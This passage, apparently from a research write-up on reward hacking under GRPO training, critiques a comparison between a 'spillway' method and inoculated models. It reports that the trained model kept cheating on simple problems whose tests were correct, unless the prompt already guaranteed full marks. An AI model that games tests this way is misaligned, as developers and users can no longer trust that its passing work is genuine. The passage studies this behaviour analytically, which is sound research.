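The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the inoculated models had no extra training before GRPO. The 200 examples also showed the same kind of cheating that GRPO would later reward, and a developer may not be able to predict what kind that will be. There were only ten new problems. Since every training problem was faulty, the model learned nothing useful, so not training it would have given the best result.

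The model also hadn't learned quite the motive the researchers intended. On simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks, it still cheated unless the prompt already guaranteed full marks.
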